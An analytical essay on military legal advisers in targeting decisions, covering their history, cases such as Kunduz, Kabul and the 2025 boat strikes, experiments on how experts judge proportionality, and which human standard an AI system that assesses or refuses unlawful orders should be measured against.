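Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires countries to have legal advisers available "when necessary" to advise commanders on applying the conventions and on what to teach troops about them. It does not require commanders to consult a lawyer before every attack or to follow the advice. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the treaty, but both rely heavily on military lawyers.

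American military lawyers gained a role in operations gradually. DeSon's *The JAG in the Arena* reports that many Air Force lawyers in Vietnam lacked the security clearance to enter the operations room ("JAG" is the usual nickname for a judge advocate, or military lawyer). After My Lai, the Pentagon set up a program to train troops in the law of war. In 1988 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the major commands to keep legal advisers immediately available during operations. A year later, Air Force lawyers worked in both the planning cells and the operations center for the invasion of Panama.

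About 5,000 military lawyers now serve on active duty, or 0.4 percent of the force (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates*). They are officers with a license to practice law. Many try criminal cases, write wills or help soldiers in disputes with landlords, so only some advise on attacks. The services have a career path for specialists in military justice but none for specialists in the law of operations (West, 2026, *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers*).

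Military lawyers often say that "JAGs advise; commanders decide." Baker and colleagues add that commanders may decide only between lawful options. But a lawyer who thinks an attack is unlawful can only object, put the objection in writing or take it to a more senior lawyer. The commander is responsible for the result, whatever the lawyer advised. Federal law forbids Defense Department officials from interfering with a military lawyer's independent advice, but the person receiving that advice usually outranks the lawyer.

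### A planned strike and a fast one

A targeting cell is the staff group that selects, checks and approves targets. Suppose it is planning to bomb a warehouse that analysts think holds rockets. The analysts compile images, intelligence reports and maps of the neighborhood. Other staff check the location against a no-strike list of hospitals, schools and similar sites, choose a weapon, and estimate how many civilians the strike would kill at a given time of day.

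The adviser reads the file and asks what evidence shows that the warehouse has a military use, how recent the information is, and who else works or sleeps there. The adviser may then call the strike lawful, unlawful, or lawful on conditions such as using a smaller bomb or attacking at night. If there are days or weeks to prepare, the adviser can also send the file back for more intelligence or ask another lawyer.

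A fast strike leaves much less room for this. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Cohen describes one in a fictional scene based on an Army lawyer's published account and his own observations. An adviser who has worked 120 twelve-hour shifts in a row is woken by a pager after three hours' sleep. On a screen in the operations center, a man is standing near a small building, and the commander asks, "Can I kill him?" The adviser doesn't know who the man is, and more than a hundred people have a personal stake in killing him.

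The adviser thinks the man is too close to the building under the rules for strikes near structures, which are cautious. But the distance is almost great enough, and the commander insists the strike will be precise enough to spare the building. By stretching the reasoning a little, the adviser could justify answering "no legal objection".

The adviser could still ask who is inside the building, what shows that the man is an enemy fighter, and whether the drone can wait until he walks away. But there is no time to check the answers. The adviser also has to distinguish law from policy. The law of armed conflict sets no fixed distance from buildings, so a strike that came too close might break the force's own rules without being a war crime.

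Cohen was an engineer officer studying law when he wrote this, so he had watched such lawyers but had not worked as one. The geographer Craig Jones, who interviewed more than 50 American and Israeli military lawyers for his book *The War Lawyers* (2020), gives a similar account. Lawyers told him they were called to operations rooms in the middle of the night to give a quick answer. A process that once took weeks or months can now take minutes, with no time for a second opinion. Jones also cites a Human Rights Watch finding that time-sensitive strikes tend to cause more civilian casualties than planned ones. Rushed legal advice can't be the whole reason, because analysts and pilots have less time too.

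### How lawyers widen and limit attacks

Jones found that commanders often wanted something close to permission from their lawyers, and sometimes moral support. One lawyer said he felt "more like a chaplain than a lawyer". Another said his advice had an "almost divine power" that could make commanders hesitate or go against their intuition.

This influence can lead a commander to cancel a strike or to carry it out. Suppose a commander is about to call off the warehouse strike because families live next door. If the adviser says the expected deaths would not be excessive, or that a smaller bomb would make the strike lawful, the commander may go ahead. One lawyer told Jones that his advice should "maximise the space for the commander to make a decision". DeSon, an Air Force lawyer, sees this as a strength because commanders more readily consult lawyers who can offer lawful alternatives.

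Legal advice can make a commander willing to attack more targets. If a strike is lawful, the lawyer has corrected the commander's unfounded doubts about it. The advice fails when the lawyer wrongly approves a strike, and the commander may then be more confident in an unlawful attack than if no lawyer had advised on it.

The lawyers Jones interviewed described their own influence, which they may overestimate. The interviews don't show how many attacks went ahead or stopped because of legal advice. Some lawyers also said that commanders who disliked their advice had told them to "stay in their lane".

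### The pressure to find a yes

Cohen argues that commanders often expect their lawyers to find a legal way to carry out the mission, and that the Army's evaluation system rewards lawyers who do. Commanders have a large say in their lawyers' evaluations. The most important part of an evaluation is a box in which a senior officer rates the lawyer's potential, and the Army may force out officers who don't get enough high marks. In Cohen's scene, the adviser knows that the commander will remember a "no legal objection" when writing the next evaluation.

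The incentive is real, but Cohen's evidence that it changes advice is weak. He relies largely on officers' general complaints about the evaluation system and doesn't compare the careers of lawyers who objected with those of lawyers who didn't. He proposes removing commanders from the evaluation of lawyers who advise on operations, much as the Army already does for military judges.

That could have a drawback. DeSon wants lawyers to visit squadrons, learn the mission and become part of the organization, because commanders can leave out a lawyer they don't know or trust. He quotes a former military judge's remark that officials sometimes design a decision process to avoid the lawyer. Independent evaluations would make it safer for an adviser to say no, but wouldn't ensure that commanders consult the adviser.

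### Kunduz and Kabul

On October 3, 2015, an American gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had meant to attack a different building, which the Taliban had reportedly seized. When the coordinates led them to an open field, they looked for a building that matched a verbal description and chose the hospital. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without the list. They sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, where nobody noticed that they were on the list.

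DeSon notes that no lawyer was aboard and mentions no legal advice from the ground. Yet one crewman doubted the instructions, saying of the people they were to shoot, "I'm not sure if that's going to be people with weapons or just anybody."

The main error was factual, since the crew had misidentified the building. But military investigators also found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. They did not call the attack a war crime, because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. A lawyer at headquarters might have checked the coordinates against the list, but anyone else there could have done so too.

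On August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, a US drone followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours and then destroyed it. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children. The team watching him had apparently mistaken water containers for explosives.

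American counterterrorism missions normally have a judge advocate in the operations center, according to Fox News, so an adviser was probably available for the Kabul strike, though it is unclear what advice the commander received. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war. The analysts were wrong that the car was carrying a bomb to the airport. If they had been right, attacking it could well have been lawful, so a lawyer who believed them could have approved the strike without making a legal mistake.

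Cohen cites the "Rendulic rule", named after a German general tried after the Second World War, under which courts judge commanders by what they knew at the time and not with hindsight. An honest and reasonable mistake of fact is not a violation, so such mistakes show that legal skill is of limited use when the facts are wrong, not that advisers are bad at recognizing unlawful orders. Jones describes another case, from Mosul in 2015, in which the coalition bombed two family homes that it had mistaken for a car-bomb factory. Only one person survived.

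### Changes to American military lawyers in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. He called them potential "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". The ABA Journal reports that he also fired the Navy's top lawyer, but West says that lawyer retired early.

Hegseth also filled the posts with two-star officers instead of three-star ones. In *How the Pentagon sidelined lawyers while testing the legal limits*, Bertrand quotes a former senior defense official who said that two-star officers sit against the wall at high-level meetings and can't get into some of them. Congress had raised the rank to three stars in 2008, after Justice Department lawyers overrode the services' objections to torture.

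These top lawyers advise the leaders of their services on matters such as personnel and litigation, and don't advise field commanders on attacks. The firings therefore affect operational advice mainly as a warning to other lawyers. Two military lawyers told Bertrand they had become nervous about giving independent opinions because they feared dismissal. But a Navy lawyer described an incentive to stay close to the law, since a future administration might look into what lawyers had approved.

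The Pentagon also authorized up to 600 military lawyers to work as temporary immigration judges, equal to about 12 percent of active-duty military lawyers. It assigned dozens more as civilian prosecutors. In June 2026 senators advanced a measure to investigate these assignments (Ioanes, 2026, *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*).

In March 2026 Hegseth ordered the services to review their legal offices within 45 days. He said the offices had become bloated and had pulled lawyers away from advising commanders in the field (Stars and Stripes, 2026). His complaint is hard to reconcile with the assignments he had authorized himself.

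The order, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), leaves the law of armed conflict to uniformed lawyers, requires the services to preserve those lawyers' independence, and allows three-star rank for the top posts again. These terms are milder than the severe weakening of legal oversight that some military lawyers had feared from the review. Under the order, evaluations should also reflect the top lawyers' control over legal work, which might reduce the pressure from commanders that worries Cohen. But Hegseth can still fire those top lawyers. Since December 2025, the law has required him to give Congress a reason within five days, but it does not limit what that reason can be.

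In May 2026 Hegseth set up a permanent panel to review the military legal system. Steven Lepper, formerly the Air Force's second-ranking uniformed lawyer, called the panel a power grab in Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026). Hegseth wrote that the panel was not meant to diminish the role of legal experts.

### The legal case for the boat strikes

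The strikes on alleged drug boats are the main test of how these lawyers now work. The table lists the events of 2025 in order. Most of the dates come from *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit over the Justice Department's legal opinion.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 25 | President Trump authorizes force against criminal groups that the government has designated as terrorist organizations |
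| August 5 | Hegseth orders lethal strikes on suspected drug boats |
| August | Southern Command's top lawyer reportedly raises legal concerns |
| September 2 | The military carries out the first strike, then attacks the survivors |
| September 5 | The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) issues its opinion |
| October 2 | The administration tells Congress that the country is in an "armed conflict" with cartels |

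The strikes had killed 234 people by September 30, 2026, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026). Another strike on November 30 killed six more, Ceder reports in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (2026).

The administration argues that drug trafficking amounts to an armed attack on the United States, so the country may defend itself under the law of armed conflict. It calls the smugglers "unlawful combatants". The OLC opinion is secret, but officials told The Intercept (2025) that it treats the drugs as lawful military targets because selling them pays for the cartels' war. The United States has long claimed the right to attack goods that finance an enemy's war, and it bombed the Islamic State's oil trucks on that basis. Many other countries reject this claim.

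Critics reply that there is no war. An armed conflict with a non-state group requires that the group be organized and armed and that the armed violence be prolonged, and the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo* (2026) holds that no cartel meets this test. At a think-tank event covered in Defense One's *Legal experts fear Trump admin is ignoring JAGs on cartel strikes* (2025), James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, said he saw "reverse engineering" in the administration's reasoning. Outside an armed conflict, smugglers are criminal suspects, and troops may not kill them just for carrying drugs. A UN expert concluded in September 2026 that the strikes may be war crimes (Campbell, *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes*, 2026).

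The critics have the better argument on the public evidence, because trafficking kills people through drugs they buy, which is not normally an armed attack under the law. The administration could answer the critics more fully by publishing the opinion, but it has refused to do so.

### What the lawyers reportedly advised

The top lawyer at Southern Command, which oversees operations in the Caribbean, raised objections in August 2025, according to NBC's sources, cited by The Independent. Bertrand reports that international-law specialists in the Pentagon general counsel's office also raised concerns, and that the office's leading expert had no part in the discussions. Maurer (2025), in *Are Military Lawyers Being Sidelined?*, thought military lawyers would probably have advised against the first strike.

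The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, categorically denied this. He said that no lawyer involved had questioned the strikes, and that lawyers had advised beforehand that the strikes were permissible. Both accounts could be partly true if the Pentagon counts only lawyers who took part in the final decisions as involved. But Southern Command's top lawyer was very likely involved, so one of the accounts is probably wrong on that point.

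Lepper told Defense One that serving lawyers say they are given the legal opinions only to carry out and are not asked for their views on them. In the lawsuit over the OLC opinion, the government maintains that few people outside the president's inner circle have had access to it, but the court found that the Pentagon has treated it as its effective law on the strikes. If both are right, many military lawyers are also applying the opinion's conclusion without having read its reasoning, as interrogators in Iraq did with the techniques from Guantánamo.

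### The second strike on September 2

The first strike left two men clinging to their overturned boat. Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, consulted his senior legal adviser, a colonel, and had the men killed in a second strike about 45 minutes after the first. Turse (2025), in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, cites an unnamed lawmaker's account of a briefing by Bradley. According to the lawmaker, Bradley said that the adviser had considered a second strike lawful and that nobody in the room had objected. The adviser's exact words are not public.

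People who saw the video said the men had waved their arms. An official said Bradley did not see this as a "two-arm surrender". But the law protects shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, even if they don't surrender. In PBS News Hour's *'That 2nd strike was a violation,' ex-military lawyer says* (2025), Lepper called the strike a violation of the laws of war. The Former JAGs Working Group, to which he belongs, said that giving or obeying such orders would be "war crimes, murder or both". Killing the survivors was a war crime if there was an armed conflict and murder if there wasn't.

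Whether the adviser made an error of law or of fact depends on what Bradley said about the men. An adviser who heard that they were still fighting might have given correct legal advice based on false facts. But if the adviser knew that they were helpless and still approved the strike, the adviser failed to recognize one of the Law of War Manual's examples of a clearly illegal order. Lack of time is a poor excuse, since 45 minutes is far longer than the adviser has in Cohen's scene. No one could have relied on the finished OLC opinion either, because it came three days later.

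According to KEYT, officers who recognize an illegal order have been advised to consider requesting retirement. Retiring would keep an officer out of the crime but leave the order for someone else to carry out. James McPherson, a former top Navy lawyer who spoke at the same event as Baker, said that if he were advising a commander on the boat strikes, he would document any unsound legal advice the commander received and offer to draft guidance to protect the commander later.

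### What nobody has counted

No published study appears to have counted how often military lawyers' advice was right. The advice is usually secret, and when a lawyer stops an unlawful attack, there is nothing to investigate. When a lawyer wrongly stops a lawful attack, the commander's annoyance may be the only sign of the mistake.

Hegseth has described a possible example of such a mistake. He wrote that in Iraq in 2005, military lawyers told his platoon not to shoot a man carrying a rocket-propelled grenade unless he was pointing it at them and intended to fire. If he remembers this correctly and the lawyers presented it as the law of armed conflict, it was a false alarm, because that law allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters who are not about to shoot. But the lawyers may have been explaining stricter rules of engagement, in which case the advice was correct.

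Researchers with access to the files could take a random sample of proposed strikes, including those that commanders rejected, and remove any mention of the advice and the outcome. Independent lawyers could then judge whether each strike was lawful on the facts available at the time. Researchers could use those judgments to assess the original advice only if the lawyers mostly agreed.

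## Experiments on whether experts judge proportionality alike

Independent lawyers are probably least likely to agree about proportionality. Researchers have asked lawyers, ethicists and officers to judge imaginary strikes. The experts generally understood the rule and responded to facts that should matter, but they disagreed widely about how much civilian harm is too much.

### Why the comparison is hard

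The proportionality rule forbids only "excessive" civilian harm. Schmitt (2024), in *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka*, takes "excessive" to mean a "significant imbalance" between the harm and the military advantage, so an attack is not unlawful just because the harm slightly outweighs the advantage.

Suppose a strike would destroy a rocket store and kill three civilians. The commander has to decide how many lives the store is worth, and the law gives no formula for this. The store's value also depends on whether the enemy has other stores and how soon it would fire the rockets. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan says that nobody can name the coefficient for converting military value into a permitted number of deaths.

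Armies sometimes set a numerical limit on the civilian deaths they will accept in an attack. The National's *How Israel moved its own goalposts on civilian deaths in Gaza bombings* (2024) reports that the United States did this between 2001 and 2018, and that its limit for killing Osama bin Laden was 30. A fixed limit makes decisions more consistent, but someone still has to judge what it should be.

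### Academics, officers and the public

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest experiment. The participants were 289 academic experts in the law or ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. They read two wartime scenarios and said how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

The researchers tested whether experts' answers converged, changed with facts that should matter, and resisted biases. Academics and officers understood the principle of proportionality in the abstract and, unlike laypeople, responded well to relevant facts. But neither the academics nor the officers reached reasonable agreement. De Wijze and colleagues conclude that the principle may not protect civilians reliably even when armies try to follow it.

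None of the three groups consisted of practicing military legal advisers, though some of the officers or academics may have done that work.

The Israel Democracy Institute reports large differences between Americans and non-Americans, among academics as well as officers. If nationality explains much of the disagreement, advisers within one army might agree more than this mixed group did. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Daniel Statman, one of the researchers, helped draft the Israeli military's ethical code and cites this result in its defense. But the officers answered questions about hypothetical attacks, so the result is poor evidence of how either army fights.

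### Lawyers judging targeted killings

An earlier experiment shows more clearly how lawyers can understand the same rule and still disagree. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016) tested 331 Israeli legal experts in June and July 2013, recruited as lawyers rather than as military advisers. Half were law graduates studying for a master's degree, and half worked in the public or private sector.

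Each lawyer read one of 16 versions of a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. In the version with the weakest justification, the plan aimed to punish the targets, who were in a car in an urban area, and did not mention whether soldiers could arrest them. Other versions gave the operation a better reason or put fewer bystanders at risk. The table shows how much each successive change affected the probability that a lawyer would call the plan proportional.

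| Change to the plan | Effect on approval | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| It prevents an attack instead of punishing one | +20.0 points | Yes |
| The attack it prevents would be more severe | −1.2 points | No |
| The targets are more senior | +7.6 points | No |
| Arrest is not feasible | +13.6 points | Borderline |
| The car is outside the urban area | +23.7 points | Yes |
| The targets are on a motorcycle, not in a car | +1.9 points | No |

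The lawyers' judgments depended on whether the killing would prevent an attack, but apparently not on how bad that attack would be. This is odd, because preventing a worse attack should count as a greater advantage. The study's design may explain it, since each lawyer saw only one plan and so could not compare a severe attack with a milder one. Only about 80 lawyers saw each version of the goal, so the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

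The lawyers' answers were strongly linked to their political views. The lawyers placed themselves on a scale from right to left, which in Israel largely follows hawkish and dovish views of the conflict with the Arabs. For an otherwise average plan, hawks had a 90.9 percent probability of approving, centrists 78.1 percent and doves 52.1 percent.

These figures imply that if a hawk and a dove from this group of lawyers separately review the same average plan, they will disagree about 48 percent of the time. Two doves will disagree about 50 percent of the time, and two hawks about 17 percent. Choosing lawyers with similar politics would therefore not guarantee agreement.

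Hawks and doves changed their answers by similar amounts when the facts changed. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues found no sign that either side processed the facts in a biased way. The two sides seem to have started with different views and then adjusted them in the same direction.

The researchers call these political preferences legally irrelevant, which may be too strong. A hawk may believe that targeted killings prevent many attacks, and a dove may believe that they provoke revenge. Both beliefs concern military advantage, which the law requires a commander to consider. The researchers could not assign political views at random, so they can't separate such beliefs from partisanship. They also suspect that ideology influences judgments about imaginary cases more than judgments about real ones.

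The choice of legal test also affected approval. When the only question was whether the expected harm was acceptable given the advantage, as in the law of armed conflict, the probability of approval was 75.9 percent. The researchers also used their own version of a stricter test that Israel's Supreme Court set in 2006. In their version, a plan also had to have a worthy goal, be effective and do as little harm to human rights as practical, and the probability of approval fell to 45.2 percent. The stricter test did not reduce the influence of politics.

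### Judging a strike after the fact

Under the Rendulic rule, anyone who assesses a past strike has to ignore how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, Broude and Levy (2019) gave descriptions of military decisions to laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience, and tested whether knowing the outcome, especially the harm to civilians, changed their verdicts.

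The bias generally appeared, though less among people with expertise. People who had made operational decisions may have been less prone to it than legal experts. If so, lawyers reviewing a strike like the one in Kabul, where the supposed bomber turned out to be an aid worker, might judge the decision more harshly than they would have beforehand. But former commanders reviewing a strike may sympathize with the person under investigation.

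Outcomes also affect how officers judge disobedience. In *Either a medal or a corporal*, Israeli officers evaluated four versions of one case. The decision maker either obeyed orders or disobeyed them to do what was appropriate, and either succeeded or failed. The officers considered the same decision more justified and better reasoned when it succeeded. A soldier who rightly refuses an order may therefore look reckless if something then goes wrong.

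Nasu (2025) argues that applying the law during operations involves different reasoning from applying it in later reviews. Commanders try to build the rules into training and supervision, while outside reviewers use them to evaluate what happened. A reviewer's disagreement with an adviser therefore doesn't necessarily mean the adviser made a mistake.

### Practicing advisers with the same cases

The closest evidence on real advisers comes from a US Naval War College workshop that Schmitt directed. Military lawyers from the United States, Israel, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, all with extensive experience advising on targets, worked through eight fictional situations with academics.

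In one scenario, a militia makes bombs in the basement of a closed textile warehouse, five meters from a city's largest hospital. In the group's analysis, the warehouse is a military target, and the attacker must consider harm to the hospital. But lawyers disagree about some of what should count as harm. The United States does not count wounded enemy fighters when judging proportionality, although it requires feasible precautions to protect them. The Red Cross does count them. If the strike would probably kill two nurses and ten wounded fighters, an adviser who follows the American position would count two deaths, and one who follows the Red Cross would count twelve.

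There is also no consensus on whether to count indirect effects, such as illness after an attack damages the sewers under the warehouse. The United States excludes remote harms because they are hard to predict, whereas the Red Cross includes indirect harm that an attacker could reasonably foresee. Advisers can thus disagree about which harms to count before they start weighing them. The group does not specify how many deaths would make the strike on the warehouse unlawful.

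The workshop was not an experiment. The organizers chose the participants carefully, and the published analysis describes the group's general approach as Schmitt saw it, not each participant's answer. It suggests that experienced advisers can agree on what to consider, but it does not measure how often they would reach the same verdict.

### Would real advisers agree more?

The people in these experiments lacked the shared doctrine, intelligence and colleagues that advisers in one army have. JINSA, an American advocacy institute that supports security cooperation with Israel, argues that legal experts' opinions on targeting deserve little weight unless the experts credibly explain the military advantage. This is a fair objection to relying on academics, but a weaker one to the 2020 study as a whole, because the officers did not agree either. However, the officers also lacked the files a targeting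 cell would have.

More data would help only if they were accurate. Just Security describes how Israeli intelligence officers estimated how many people were in buildings in Gaza. They used phone and Wi-Fi activity to estimate what share of a neighborhood had left, then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate. If half the neighborhood had left, they presumed that a building with ten residents held five. But families tend to leave together, so such a building might well hold ten people or none. Advisers who all accepted the figure of five might agree with each other while relying on a wrong number.

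Shared doctrine can also change. *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (Modirzadeh 2025) describes an effort by some American military lawyers to define how the law would apply in a large war against an enemy such as China. If they succeed, American advisers may agree more with each other but less with lawyers elsewhere.

Influence from colleagues probably increases agreement too. In the Australian bomb-maker experiment, soldiers' support for a strike depended partly on what their unit thought of it. But people who influence each other can converge on a bad answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right than agreement among people who judged alone.

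A second reply is that experts would agree far more about clear violations. Statman accepts this, saying that when armies kill civilians intentionally, "everyone knows that's murder." Even in proportionality judgments, disagreement should matter less in extreme cases. Suppose ten advisers would accept at most 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 civilian deaths for the same target. All ten would approve a strike expected to kill one civilian and reject one expected to kill 50. If the strike were expected to kill ten, six would approve and four would object.

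Defenders of the rule add that it was never meant to produce a single number. A commentator quoted in the legal magazine JUSTICE argues that the test is a reasonable expectation of the harm, balanced against the military gain, rather than a precise calculation beforehand. According to the Law of War Manual, quoted in Articles of War's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality*, commanders must decide in good faith based on the information they have, and may act decisively in doubtful cases.

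This is a good reason not to prosecute a commander whose honest estimate differs from a professor's. It does not help the people living near the target, since the strike might go ahead under one reasonable adviser and not another. It also means that, in the disputed middle range, a researcher can't count either answer as a miss or a false alarm.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a test of language models, similarly places attacks on infrastructure with both civilian and military uses in a legal "grey zone", because their legality depends on proportionality and precautions. It treats the choice of a purely civilian target as an apparent violation. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) varied facts such as the number of civilian victims, much as the targeted-killing study did, but it asked 20 models whether to start a war, not whether to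 approve a strike.

No one appears to have repeated the 2016 or 2020 experiments with practicing legal advisers. Anyone repeating them could also observe people making decisions instead of relying on questionnaires. Researchers writing in the Australian Army Journal (2026) used realistic simulations to observe decisions about whether to shoot, but they did not study proportionality.

### What the researchers propose instead

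*In Bello Proportionality* (de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022), by three of the researchers, argues that the wide disagreement they had found casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good person rather than a rule or calculation. For a strike, this would mean asking how a commander of good character who took civilian lives seriously would decide.

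That might help a commander who wants to decide well, but it is unlikely to produce agreement. The ten advisers whose limits ranged from 2 to 20 could all be conscientious. An investigator would also find it hard to judge a commander's character from a strike file.

Amichai Cohen, who directs the Israel Democracy Institute's national security program, would focus on what the military does before an attack and how it investigates the harm afterwards. Investigators can check whether the staff looked for civilians, considered a smaller bomb or waited for a better moment. But a careful staff can still approve a strike that kills too many people, so these checks would not show whether the adviser recognized an unlawful attack.

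## The average soldier or the legal adviser as the standard for AI

When legal experts disagree about whether a strike is lawful, there is no common answer for an AI system to match. For most other orders, a system's judgment can usefully be compared with a person's, but the result depends on which person. The same system might judge better than a tired private and worse than a military lawyer who can consult the target file. An army that replaced both people with the system might then carry out more unlawful orders than before.

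### Four possible standards

Researchers could compare an AI system with the average soldier, the reasonable soldier of legal doctrine, a legal adviser, or the whole chain of soldier, commander and lawyer. Each comparison assumes a different task and different information.

| Standard | Task | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Average soldier | Decide whether to carry out an order, often within seconds | What the soldier sees, what the superior said, past training |
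| Reasonable soldier | Refuse manifestly unlawful orders | The circumstances the soldier knew at the time |
| Legal adviser | Judge a planned attack in advance, including doubtful cases | The target file, the rules of engagement, answers to questions |
| Whole chain | Stop unlawful orders before anyone carries them out | All of this, divided among people who may not share it |

How well the average soldier recognizes unlawful orders is an empirical question, though nobody has measured it well. The reasonable soldier, by definition, recognizes every manifestly unlawful order, so a system that met this standard would recognize every order to shoot prisoners. But the standard requires very little when an order's illegality is hard to see.

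A chain of legal advisers and soldiers can be harder for an AI system to match than any one person in it, because the chain has several chances to stop an unlawful order. Suppose, hypothetically, that legal advisers stop 70 of every 100 unlawful orders and soldiers refuse 6 of the 30 that reach them. The army then carries out 24. If an AI system as good as the advisers replaced everyone in the chain, the army would carry out 30. A real chain may stop fewer orders than in this example, because soldiers who assume that a lawyer has approved an order have less reason to question it.

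### Arkin's argument for the soldier standard

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin drew on the Army's 2006 survey of troops in Iraq and set a modest standard for armed robots. He did not expect a machine to behave perfectly in battle, but he was convinced that it could behave more ethically than human soldiers. If it did, fewer civilians would die, even though the machine would still make mistakes.

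Arkin gave several reasons for expecting this. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure who someone is. It could have better sensors than a soldier, combine information faster, and feel no anger or fear. It need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. A robot serving beside soldiers could also report violations, and its presence alone might make the soldiers behave better.

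The point about reporting seems the most relevant to unlawful orders. Many soldiers in the 2006 survey would not report a comrade even for killing an innocent person, and a robot has no comrades to protect. Most of the other advantages concern mistakes soldiers make on their own, such as firing in panic. A robot without anger would not avenge a dead friend, but it would also lack the revulsion that seems to have stopped James Dursi at My Lai. Unless its designers had taught it to refuse, it would have carried out Lieutenant Calley's orders more reliably than his own platoon did.

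Arkin's laboratory did want to build legal limits into its robots, and he listed the problems it still had to solve. One was turning the law into a form that machines could use. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have made this much easier because they can read treaties and manuals as written. Another was telling fighters from civilians, and knowledge of the law does not help a machine recognize whether a man is carrying a rifle or a farm tool.

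One reply to Arkin is that his argument needs a machine to have a lower error rate than soldiers, but the survey he cites does not give soldiers' error rate. Of the dozen survey findings he listed, most concern soldiers' opinions, their leaders, or their willingness to report comrades. A few concern conduct, but none shows how often soldiers failed to recognize an unlawful order or obeyed one.

A machine that did better than soldiers with a poor record might still be unacceptable. Suppose soldiers carried out five of every hundred orders to shoot prisoners and a machine carried out four. The machine would be better, but few people would want an army to buy it. An army can also put a soldier on trial for obeying such an order, whereas Arkin listed responsibility for a machine's actions among his unsolved problems.

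Arkin's comparison is still the right one for an army that must choose today between sending soldiers and sending machines. If the machine would kill fewer civilians, its remaining faults are a poor reason to send soldiers instead. But the comparison doesn't show that the machine is good enough, because engineers may be able to fix faults in it that no army has managed to train out of people.

Comparing AI with the average soldier or legal adviser also leaves out how armies use it. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* notes that claims about AI improving compliance with the law are in tension with reports from Gaza, where using AI to speed up targeting risked encouraging people to rely on unverified output. A system that made fewer mistakes per strike could still contribute to more unlawful deaths if it led an army to strike much more often.

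### The case for the adviser standard

The law excuses some soldiers who obey unlawful orders, on the grounds that they could not reasonably have known the orders were unlawful. That excuse does not apply to an AI system trained on the treaties, manuals and case law. But such a system can still fail to recognize that a rule it has learned applies to a given order, just as a lawyer can.

Armies may also use AI for the legal adviser's work. The Air Force JAG Corps' *Large Language Models* predicts that military lawyers will find more and more situations in which using an approved model seems best for their clients. The Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2026), a US Army publication, warns that leaders lack the legal training to fight a large war without a lawyer readily available. A commander without one might well ask an AI model. That makes sense if the model's answers are better than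 officers' own judgment, but how far the commander should trust them depends on how they compare with a lawyer's.

One good objection to holding every AI system to the legal adviser's standard is that advisers often have more facts. Designers can't fairly expect a drone with one camera and an order to reach the same verdict as a lawyer who has read the whole file. A system connected to every intelligence feed, however, has more facts than the adviser. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, argues that AI tools change what commanders can foresee and compare before an attack, and so change the facts on which they base legal judgments. A lawyer who relies on the system's estimate of civilian deaths therefore can't check the system independently.

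Advisers also disagree about contested cases, and they are sometimes badly wrong. Lieutenant Colonel Beaver recommended the Guantánamo interrogation techniques in 2002, and an AI system that matched her judgment would have done the same.

A legal adviser also does more than answer legal questions. Military lawyers have some legal protection when they object, and West wants Congress to shield them further from political pressure. A model has no comparable protection. A developer or an army that disliked its objections could retrain it until it stopped objecting, and a test of its legal knowledge would not detect this weakness.

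The standard should depend on the system's job. A system that carries out orders should at least refuse the manifestly unlawful ones, as the law requires of soldiers. A system that reviews planned strikes should do as well as the lawyers who review them now. If a system replaces several people, researchers should compare it with all of them together.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

If a commander gives an unlawful order to ten soldiers, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The chance that at least one refuses is therefore about 65 percent.

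If ten soldiers each independently refuse 10 percent of unlawful orders, the chance that at least one refuses a given order is about 65 percent. If ten copies of one AI model also refuse 10 percent of such orders but always decide alike, that chance is only 10 percent. To match the ten soldiers, the model would have to refuse about 65 percent of the time. A model that refused half of all unlawful orders would be five times as likely to refuse as the average soldier, but the commander would still meet a refusal less often than with the ten soldiers.

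How much this matters depends on how many of the ten the commander needs. If the plan needs all of them, a single refusal stops it, so the soldiers are the better safeguard. If one willing shooter is enough, the soldiers stop the killing only if all ten refuse. The chance of that is one in ten billion, compared with 10 percent for the copies.

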